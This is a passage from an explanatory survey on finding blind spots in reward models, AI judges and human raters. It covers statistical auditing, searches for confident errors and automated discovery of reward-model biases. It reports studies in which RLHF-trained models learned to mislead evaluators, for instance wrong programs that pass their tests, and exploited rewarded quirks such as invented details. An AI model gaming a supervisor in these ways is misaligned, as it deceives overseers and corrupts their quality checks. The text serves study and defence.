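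- invented sources: 24% × 5% / 2% = 60%

Numbered lists are more common than invented sources among the errors, so someone who looks only at errors might choose the wrong explanation. Dividing each group's share of the errors by its share of all answers corrects this.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because these methods are designed to return slices with high error rates. Domino's large γ raises its slices' error rates by grouping cases with the same kind of error and separating them from similar cases without errors. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so its slices contain no correctly classified cases. HiBug2 avoids the problem by assigning attributes to every image, including those the classifier got right.

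### Collecting every case that fits a description

The remedy is to take a proposed description, collect all the cases that fit it, and only then measure the error rate. Doing this by hand is slow, and searching for keywords misses too much. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 5.9% of the texts about a hotel's location. A longer list of search terms found 65%, but writing it required reading nearly a third of the relevant texts first. These figures come from Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, who developed a tool called SemSlicer that gives the job to language models:

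1. Turn the description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" A language model can suggest improvements to the wording, and a person can edit it.
2. Choose eight varied examples from the data and have a strong language model answer the question for them. If almost all the answers are the same, it can write extra examples to balance them.
3. Give the question and the answered examples to a smaller, cheaper model, which then checks every case in the dataset.

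Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 known groups in four collections of text. They measured F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. The best version, in which a person helped with the wording, had an average F1 of 75.9%. It scored 88.6% on artificial examples of hate speech but only 59.2% on CivilComments, where mistakes in the crowdworkers' group labels may explain part of the disagreement. Collecting one group from 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. The tests used GPT-4 and a model with 11 billion parameters, both now far behind the best available models.

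The groups that SemSlicer collected were accurate enough to reveal weaknesses. A classifier did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 true groups, and also on all 7 of the corresponding SemSlicer groups. SemSlicer produced one false alarm, for hate speech about gay people. The classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true group, close to its average of 69.4%, but 63.8% on SemSlicer's version.

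A short calculation shows why a rough collection can be good enough. If a share P of the collected cases really belongs to the region, then

measured error rate = P × error rate in the region + (1 − P) × error rate elsewhere

If 60% of the collected answers had invented sources, the supervisor's measured error rate would be about 38%. That is well below its true error rate of 60% on answers with invented sources, but still easy to notice. If only 10% had invented sources, which is the precision of the name "answers with citations", the measured rate would be under 10%. Missing some members of the region does less harm, as long as they are similar to the rest.

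The difficulty for a supervisor is finding a question that a language model can answer. A model can't tell whether a source exists, for example, unless it can look the source up. SemSlicer only collects the cases, so someone still has to get trusted labels for enough of them to measure the error rate. The slice discovery methods that suggest the descriptions need many more labels. In their CelebA experiment, Yu and colleagues searched for slices among 19,867 labelled portraits.

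## Spending a limited number of trusted checks

Experts may have time to recheck only a few hundred of a supervisor's judgements. Their choice of cases determines which blind spots they can find, and the number of regions they examine affects how many of their findings are false alarms.

### What random checks find

If an expert rechecks 500 of the 10,000 answers at random, about 10 will have invented sources, and the supervisor will have misgraded about 6 of those. The expert will find about 25 grading errors in all, so roughly a quarter will involve invented sources, which is enough for someone who looks up the sources to notice the pattern.

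Rarer regions easily escape. If a region contains 0.1% of all answers, the chance that 500 random checks miss it entirely is

(1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 61%

Even if the supervisor misgrades 60% of the answers in this region, the chance of finding one of those errors is only 26%. About 3,000 checks would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer from the region, misgraded or not.

The problem is worse when the rare cases are the ones that matter. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider a classifier that detects web pages with hate speech so that advertisements can be kept off them. Suppose 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier labels 95% of each kind of page correctly. An inspector would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one with hate speech that the classifier missed, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged.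 Reading only the pages the classifier passed would hardly help, because about 19,000 of the 20,000 would remain.

Still, random checks give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate and don't depend on anyone's idea of where to look, so it makes sense to reserve some of the budget for them.

### Searching for confident errors

A common shortcut is to check the cases about which a model is least sure. This finds many errors, but it misses those that the model makes with confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, designed a search for confident errors. It needs only a classifier's answers and confidence scores, plus an expert who can label a limited number of cases:

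1. Take the cases that the classifier assigned to the class of interest with confidence above 65%.
2. Divide them into groups, each defined by a short rule. The algorithm prefers rules that pick out cases with similar features and similar confidence.
3. Check one random case from each group.
4. From then on, check a case from whichever group has the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 log(all checks so far) / checks in this group)

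The reward for a check was 1 if it revealed an error and 0 if not, minus 0.2 times the cost of checking that case. For text, the cost depended on length.

Step 4 treats the search as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. The first term of the formula favours groups that have yielded errors, and the second favours groups that the expert has hardly checked. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older checks less weight as a group runs out of unchecked cases, because each error found leaves fewer to find.

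Suppose the expert has made 100 checks, including 20 in group A that found 5 errors and 2 in group B that found none. Ignoring costs and the adjustment for older checks, A scores 0.25 + 0.68 = 0.93 and B scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the next check goes to B. The algorithm would return to A only after about 11 checks in B without an error. With 30 groups like B, it would use over 300 checks on them before returning to A.

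The researchers tested the method on four datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Why the classifier makes confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about films, positive or negative | 10,000 | Some kinds of negative sentence are missing from the training data |
| Sentences about films, subjective or objective | 10,000 | Some kinds of sentence are missing from the training data |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 50,000 | The classifier trained on reviews of electronics and then judged reviews of books |
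| Photographs of cats and dogs | 25,000 | All the dogs in the training data are black, and none of the cats are |

The expert could check 20% of the cases in the search, which is a generous limit. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared strategies by *cumulative regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best group. Their method had lower regret than checking at random, checking the least confident cases or checking the cases least like the training data. They plot these gains but give no overall figure. They report that errors were more concentrated in their groups than in random groups of the same sizes. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors are spread, was 32% to 37% lower. On the Amazon reviews, an existing bandit algorithm did slightly better than theirs when both used the same groups.

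The search on the photographs made many checks in a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, which the classifier tended to mistake for cats, and fewer in a group of white cats.

Like an auditor, the method works only if the available features distinguish the cases with errors from the rest. In the running example, a feature that records whether an answer cites a source would help somewhat. The supervisor misgrades 9.5% of the answers with citations and 3.9% of the others, so 500 checks among the answers with citations would find about 30 errors on invented sources, compared with 6 from random checks. But an expert would first have to find out which group has the higher error rate. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference would require about 300 checks in each group, or 600 in total, which is more than the whole budget.

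### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look for web pages that the hate speech classifier or a similar classifier for adult content would misclassify. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. The bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what each page contained.

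The first designs failed. Workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers started showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Splitting the job into two tasks, one for each kind of error, solved much of the problem.

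The researchers compared the results with a standard quality check, which samples the same number of pages from each level of the classifier's confidence:

| Classifier | Errors among pages from the standard check | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. A new model trained on some of the workers' finds classified the others well but did poorly on errors from the standard check, so the workers had found consistent weaknesses that the standard check had missed.

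Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so they had already rejected many candidates. The method therefore saves trusted checks, but not necessarily human effort. The submissions also don't show how common an error is, because workers chose pages they thought the classifier had got wrong. For an AI judge, the equivalent would be paying people to write bad answers that the judge approves. Vandenhof and Law's *Contradict the Machine* gives people a more specific target. An algorithm first approximates the model's confident predictions with simple rules, and workers then look for examples that break those rules.

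### Errors beyond the stated confidence

Even a calibrated classifier makes some confident errors. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that a search for confident errors may therefore show only that the model works as expected. They argue that the search should look for places where errors are more common than the confidence scores imply, and measure this with a ratio:

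errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over all the cases checked

If an expert checks 100 cases with 90% confidence, 10 errors are expected. Finding 25 gives a ratio of 2.5.

Their own search gives each error a reward of log(1 / (1 − confidence)), which is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. It also favours errors that are spread out, so that the expert doesn't keep finding similar ones. After each check, a simple statistical model updates its estimate of where errors are likely.

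Maurer and Bennette used versions of the same four datasets, with 100 checks among 1,000 cases. On the photographs, the median ratio for their search was 1.6 times the ratio for the bandit method, which did no better than checking the least confident cases. Their search also usually did best on the Amazon reviews. On the two sets of sentences about films, all the methods did about equally well, because the classifiers were most overconfident just above the 65% threshold, where any method would select cases to check.

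The objection matters when someone acts on the supervisor's doubts, for example by sending uncertain cases to an expert. It matters less when training uses only the supervisor's grades, because the trained model can then learn a consistent error whether or not the supervisor was sure. Many human raters don't report their confidence, in which case their overall error rate can serve as the expected rate. The answers with invented sources would then have a ratio of 60% / 5% = 12.

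### False alarms

If someone tests 1,000 harmless regions at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look bad by chance. Even with 8 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

The simplest protection is for an expert to use the first batch of checks to choose a few suspicious regions, then check new cases from each. The new checks also test the description of the region, which people often get wrong. For example, 20 new answers that fit the description "answers with invented sources" will contain about 12 errors if the description is right, but only about one if the supervisor is no worse on them than on other answers.

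When new cases are unavailable, a stricter test can help. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 1,000 regions, each is flagged only if its result is significant at 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose the invented sources are one of the 1,000 regions and the expert finds 6 errors in 10 such answers. At the ordinary error rate of 5%, the chance of 6 or more errors is about 0.000003, so the region is easily flagged. The chance of 5 or more is 0.00006, so 5 errors would narrowly miss the threshold. A random sample of 500 answers would detect this blind spot about two times in three, but would nearly always miss a milder one, such as a region of the same size with an error rate of 15%.

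### Testing regions one after another

The Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which is awkward in an open-ended search. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool called Slice Finder that tests regions as it finds them. It begins with regions defined by one feature, such as "married", and adds conditions only to those that have not already proved bad. A region counts as bad if its average loss is significantly higher than the average elsewhere and the difference is also large. The measure of size is

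√2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

If each error counts as a loss of 1, the effect size is about 0.23 for answers with citations and 1.5 for answers with invented sources. With the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, Slice Finder would reject the broader description, "answers with citations", and add conditions to it.

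To limit false alarms, Slice Finder uses *alpha-investing*, which starts with a small budget of permitted error, uses some on each test, and adds more whenever a test finds a problem. This controls the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings. Slice Finder tests large regions first and risks its whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most real problems appear early. This suits common faults better than rare ones, because early tests that find nothing can use up the budget before the search reaches small regions.

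The tool can find large regions with few labels. On census data with 30,000 people, it found mostly the same regions from a random sample of about 230 people (1/128 of the data) as from the full set. The largest of the top regions in the full data contained 14,065 married people. This comparison left out the significance tests, so it doesn't show that the tool could have confirmed those regions from 230 labels.

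### Accepting a few false flags

A false alarm costs an expert some time, whereas a missed blind spot may affect everything the supervisor grades. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, therefore limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged groups that don't deserve the flag. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as an error rate five points above average.
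2. Measure how far each group exceeds it on data that the model has not trained on.
3. Draw many random samples from these data, with repetition, to see how much each measurement varies by chance. Use this to calculate the group's p-value, which is small if the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.
4. Apply the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. Put the m p-values in order and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × α / m. Flag the k groups with the smallest p-values.

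With 1,000 groups and a permitted false discovery rate α of 10%, twenty groups could be flagged if the twentieth smallest p-value were at most 0.002. The Bonferroni correction at the same level would require each of the twenty p-values to be at most 0.0001.

Cherian and Candès applied this method to COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They examined combinations of race, sex and age among 6,781 people and flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average. Earlier work had concentrated on Black defendants, but the new audit flagged nearly every group of people under 25. In tests on income data, fewer than 5% of flags were false on average, although the method permitted 10%.

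The guarantee holds for overlapping groups when each judgement is either right or wrong, so it suits an audit of a supervisor. But it assumes large samples and no vanishingly small groups. If there are too many possible groups to list, Cherian and Candès suggest using half of the checked cases to find groups and the other half to test them. Researchers are still improving the tests for individual groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates the p-values differently but keeps the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares several tests on simulated data with 1,000 cases in 26 groups, or about 38 cases per group, which is closer to the budget for a typical expert audit.

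### Blind spots that grow during training

All these calculations assume that the checked cases resemble the ones the supervisor will judge later. Training breaks this assumption, because it pushes a model towards whatever the supervisor overrates. An idealised version of this training changes the probability of each response as follows:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score / β)

A smaller β lets the model move further from its original behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. The last two columns apply the formula to it:

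| Response | True quality | Supervisor's score | Original probability | With β = 0.05 | With β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% | 89% | 31% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% | 5% | 0% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 5% | 69% |
| Average quality | | | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The supervisor overrates C, but C is rare at first, and the supervisor correctly prefers A to B. Moderate training therefore improves the model. With more training, C becomes dominant and average quality falls below its starting point, although the average score keeps rising. An auditor checking the original responses could have found C and still dismissed it because it affected only 2% of the output.

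A blind spot grows like this only if the supervisor scores the bad response above the alternatives. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question, and the supervisor approves an honest "I don't know" 10% of the time and an answer with an invented source 60% of the time. Training will then encourage invented sources on such questions, even if the supervisor approves ordinary correct answers more often than either.

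*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The language model being trained on those scores learned to apologise persistently, and did so until training collapsed.

### When people are the supervisor

People can notice constant apologies, but training might also produce errors that they don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on human ratings or an imitation of them. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs:

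| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. Their wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used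 a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. They still consider the general risk plausible.

The original study is therefore best read as showing what happens when a supervisor lacks the information to judge correctness. A supervisor who can't look up sources is in the same position. In separate evidence from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. In a test about marketplace products, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

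### Checking the highest-scored outputs

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that errors among the highest-scored responses cause most of the harm in training. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in that paper's analysis, then under the formula above the top tenth of the original responses supplies 63% of the trained model's output when β is 0.1 and over 99% when β is 0.02. A trusted check on one of these responses therefore reveals much more about the trained model than a check on a typical response.

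These high-scoring errors can look impressive. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model scored one response to a mathematics problem above 99.8% of the others. The response was long and laid out in steps, but its answer was wrong.

How far up the scores to check depends on how hard the developer will optimise. A simple form of optimisation, *best-of-n*, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses bell-shaped scores where correct responses have the higher average but wrong ones vary more. Increasing n helps at first, but eventually the best wrong response outscores the best correct one. This happens at roughly

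n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point is at about 7 responses. If the standard deviations instead differ by 0.25, it is at about 3,000, so a test with 100 responses would give no warning. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses labelled outcomes to audit the top scores and separate data to test a rule for how far to optimise.

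Zhang and colleagues use the highest-scored responses to improve the supervisor. An AI judge scores responses against a list of criteria, and another model compares the top two and adds criteria that distinguish them. On medical questions, a model trained with the original criteria beat a comparison model 21.7% of the time, and one trained with criteria refined on varied, high-quality responses beat it 34.4% of the time. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the winners, so the experiment could not reveal GPT-4.1's own blind spots.

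Checking only the highest-scored answers doesn't give an estimate of the overall error rate. A developer can look for errors among those answers and still estimate the overall rate by also checking a random sample of the rest and recording how each case was chosen. For example, an expert could check the 100 highest-scored answers and a random 400 of the other 9,900. Counting each error among the 400 as 24.75 errors, and each error among the top 100 as one, gives an unbiased estimate of the number of errors in all 10,000.

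As training proceeds, the expert should repeat these checks on new outputs from the current model, because it may produce kinds of answer that the original almost never gave. A quick look is not enough. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can be misled in the same way as the evaluators.

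## Using language models to name the biases of reward models and AI judges

Language models can suggest large numbers of possible biases in a supervisor and write the examples needed to test them. For instance, to find out whether a reward model favours apologies, a researcher can have a language model add an apology to a thousand responses and compare each response's scores with and without it. Researchers have used this approach on reward models and AI judges, and related methods to describe the choices of human raters.

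### Measuring one bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for *attributes*, features of a response that a short description can capture, such as "ends with 'Hope this helps!'". To test an attribute A, they make pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in A. They then calculate two numbers:

R(A) = average of (reward model's score with A − its score without A)

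J(A) = share of pairs in which a stronger judge prefers the response with A, counting a tie as half

Here, an attribute A counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favours the attribute and the judge disfavours it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a second supervisor that provides the reference signal.

Rewriting responses to add the attribute avoids two problems with the simpler test of comparing responses that already contain it with responses that don't, provided that the edit changes nothing else. Those responses might differ in many other ways, and a rare attribute might not appear at all. Wang and colleagues told the rewriting models to make minimal changes, and for the final tests they used models from three companies, so that a result was less likely to depend on how one model rewrites. For all but one of the attributes that reached the final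 test, more than 91% of the rewritten responses contained the attribute.

Some edits still changed more than the attribute. In one published example, a user asks how to sneak into a concert and the original response is a five-word refusal. The 29-word rewrite adds a list of mistakes that get people caught. If the reward model scores the rewrite higher, the reason could be the added advice or that the refusal is less curt.

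### Proposing and refining candidates

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice or for help with a workplace email:

1. A language model writes a varied set of prompts on the topic.
2. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. Another language model sees several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores at this step, so that the model looks for faults in the answers that actually scored highest.
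4. After merging similar proposals, the search keeps 64 candidates.
5. It measures R(A) and J(A) for each candidate on 16 prompts and keeps 16 candidates. It favours those that no other candidate beats on both measures.
6. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search tests these on 32 prompts. It repeats this step until it has completed five rounds of testing, and keeps ten candidates at the end.
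7. It tests the final candidates on new prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

The researchers then removed near-duplicates and any attribute that they didn't think people would find undesirable.

Searching by topic matters because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. The model Wang and colleagues studied favoured lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mixture of prompts. Refining the candidates also seems to help. With 320 candidates in total, a search with five rounds did best, followed by three rounds and then one. The researchers ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence.

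### Seventeen candidates

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard benchmark for reward models at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge, with the effect required to appear with at least two of the three rewriting models. The other seven did not meet this standard, although they had passed an earlier test on new prompts.

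These examples come from the full list of 17:

| Topic | Candidate bias |
|---|---|
| Python debugging | Ends with "Hope this helps!" |
| Made-up events | Claims to have run a search and reports what it found |
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a citation |
| Political opinions | Puts three spaces between words |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing |
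| Help with unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that lead to getting caught |
| Help with unethical behaviour | Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour to the police |

Few people would have listed some of these in advance, and others are debatable. For example, suggesting professional help is condescending when someone asks whether the rapper Tupac is hiding in Cuba, but it might be right for someone frightened by a conspiracy theory. The suggestion is on the list because the judge usually preferred responses without it and the researchers agreed.

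The triple spaces surprised Wang and colleagues most. One of the sampled responses happened to contain a typing error, and the search developed the idea from there:

| Stage | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| First variation | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Second variation | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
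| Third variation | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two attributes weren't biases, because they lowered the reward model's score. They probably survived because the judge so consistently preferred responses without them. None of the sampled responses on this topic contained triple spaces, so nobody could have found the preference for them by reading those responses and their scores. The same preference appeared on most but not all of the other topics that called for conversational text.

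### Invented details

Wang and colleagues suspected that the candidate about quoting officials was part of a broader preference, so they wrote their own attribute, the inclusion of specific, subtly false details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the altered response only 15.6% of the time.

Skywork-V2-8B is a *Bradley–Terry* model, so a score difference of d corresponds to a predicted chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) that a person would prefer the higher-scored response. A difference of 2.52 gives a 93% chance, and the 0.41 for triple spaces gives 60%.

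This weakness resembles the supervisor's tolerance of invented sources in the running example. The search described the weakness too narrowly, as a preference for unsupported quotations, whereas the running example's description, "answers with citations", was too broad. A developer who fixed only the preference for unsupported quotations might leave the reward model favouring every other kind of invented detail.

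The harm a bias does in training depends on how often the language model already produces the favoured feature, as well as on the size of the bias. Under the formula for idealised training in the previous section, with β = 1, an extra 2.52 points makes a response about 12 times more likely relative to the alternatives. An extra 0.41 points makes it only 1.5 times more likely, so a language model that almost never uses triple spaces would still almost never use them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, for much the same reason, that language models might not pick up some of the biases they found during training.

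### Testing whether the search misses planted biases

To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases that simple text matching could detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings and using lists. They used one reward model as both the reward model and the judge, raising its scores for responses with the planted attribute in the first role and lowering them in the second. They added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score, then checked whether the first proposals included the planted attribute.

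The language model often proposed the right attribute even when noise almost hid the attribute's effect on the scores. Detection depended more on how often the attribute appeared in the sampled responses, and was best when many responses had it and many lacked it.

Each detection rate comes from only ten trials, so a rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 76%. The planted attributes were also familiar ones that a language model might mention without using the scores, so the test provides little evidence about detecting unfamiliar biases. The test covers only the first proposals, not the later rounds.

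In the running example, 2% of answers cite an invented source, so if the language model saw ten answers at a time, there would be an 82% chance that none of the ten cited one. The later variations can introduce attributes that no sampled response contained, as happened with the triple spaces, but only if an earlier candidate leads to them. Finding no biases on 13 of the 20 topics therefore doesn't prove that the reward model has none there.

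### BiasScope and AI judges

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, search for biases in AI judges that choose between two answers. They use pairs in which one answer is known to be better, so they don't need a stronger judge to decide when the judge has erred. BiasScope starts with a library of seven known biases and a second language model, the "teacher":

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include a randomly chosen bias from the library, while trying to keep the answer wrong.
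2. The judge chooses an answer and explains its choice.
3. Whenever it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
5. To test a proposed bias, the teacher adds it to every wrong answer in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The bias joins the library if the judge's error rate rises.
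6. The process repeats, up to four times in total, with the larger library.

The biases that passed included a preference for unusual information and a preference for answers that match the wording of a source exactly. The last column of the table gives the average error rate over all the biases that passed for each judge:

| Judge | Biases that passed | Original error rate | Error rate with biases added |
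|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The test is lenient because a bias passes if it raises the error rate at all. If a harmless rewrite changed the judge's choice at random on 100 of the 620 pairs, the error rate would typically move by about 1.6 points, and it would rise about half the time. The average rises in the table are well above this, so many of the biases are probably real, but the counts may include some that passed by luck. Selecting and measuring the biases on the same pairs also exaggerates their effect.

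Length may also explain much of the effect. In a separate test on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs, added biases raised LLaMA's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. The rate fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length. For Mistral, the three figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause because a small rise remained, but most of the rise disappeared when the answers were shortened. Shortening them may also have removed some of the added bias.

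Lai and colleagues then used ten of the biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They added each bias to the wrong answer in all 620 pairs, which gave 6,200 new pairs, and kept the 1,341 that the model Qwen3-32B misjudged whichever answer came first. Human annotators removed 163 pairs whose two answers had the same outcome, leaving 1,178. Four of five leading models at the time did no better than guessing. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, and the best model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, did so 20.4% of the time.

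These figures show that weaknesses can carry over between models. All ten biases came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest judge in the table, so a developer might search a small model first and test the results on a larger one. The figures don't measure how often the judges err in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only pairs that had already fooled another model.

BiasScope's design also leaves gaps. It rewrites only wrong answers, so it looks for features that make a judge overrate them and could miss features that make a judge underrate correct ones. It may also miss errors that come from ignorance. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judgement *bias*, in which something irrelevant to quality changes the verdict, from a judgement *error*, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality. A judge that accepts 7 as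 the square root of 36 has made an error in this sense. A judge that consistently accepts a certain kind of false algebra has a blind spot, but changing the tone or layout of the answers may never expose it.

### Training a model to explain a reward model

Most proposed explanations are wrong, and testing each one requires several rewrites. *RewardExplainer* uses the test results to train a model to propose better ones. A small language model first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of why a reward model scored one response above another. It then proposes several explanations for each pair, and a rewriting model tests them in both directions. Adding the proposed feature to the lower-scored response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored response should lower its score. Further training makes the small model more likely to propose explanations that pass both tests.

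On 300 new pairs scored by one reward model, 48% of the small model's explanations passed both tests, up from 32% before it was trained on test results. The figure was 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. If each rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower a score, about a quarter of explanations would pass by chance. More than half of the trained model's explanations still failed, so even a fluent and plausible explanation needs testing.

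From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, the researchers identified six possible biases:

- padding an answer with extra words
- using polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own context back
- covering more than the user asked about
- sounding decisive
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

To illustrate the last one, they take an answer that predicts about 70% accuracy and add that there is "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate. That range would be useful if it came from a calculation but misleading if the model had made it up. GPT-5.5 helped decide which explanations counted as biases, based on whether they seemed unrelated to the real quality of a response.

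### Finding patterns in human choices with sparse autoencoders

Many reward models learn from records of which of two responses a person chose. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns in these records directly, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that turns its input into a set of features and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. Only a few features can be nonzero for any given input, so each one tends to represent something people can recognise.

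Researchers often use sparse autoencoders with tens of thousands of features to study what happens inside language models. Movva and colleagues needed only 32, because they wanted to describe how two responses differ:

1. Turn responses A and B into embeddings and subtract one from the other. The difference, d, is a list of 1,536 numbers.
2. Calculate 32 features from d, keep the strongest (about four per pair on average) and set the rest to zero. The result is z.
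3. Reconstruct the difference from z. Train the network to make the reconstruction, d̂, as close as possible to d by minimising the squared distance |d − d̂|².
4. Show a language model five pairs with a high value for one feature, and ask what distinguishes the responses. Test its description on 300 other pairs, and discard the feature if the description doesn't predict the feature's values.
5. Use the remaining features to predict which response people chose, while allowing for length:

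chance that people choose A = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the method fits α, β and γ to the data. A feature's value is positive if A has more of the quality and negative if B does. If A refuses a request and B answers it with emojis, the "refusal" feature might be 2.1, the "emoji" feature −1.3 and nearly all the others zero. If β is negative for refusals, people tend to choose the response that doesn't refuse.

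The first four steps don't use people's choices. They show what the dataset could measure, because people can't show a preference for something that never differs between the two responses. For example, if both responses always cite real sources, the choices don't show how people treat invented ones.

Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets. These are some of the patterns they found, with the change in a response's chance of being the one people chose:

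| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
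| Reddit | Gives anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The refusals on LMArena are the clearest sign of a problem. Movva and colleagues found that responses with high values of the refusal feature rightly refused toxic requests, while the other response often contained unsafe material, and people overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response.

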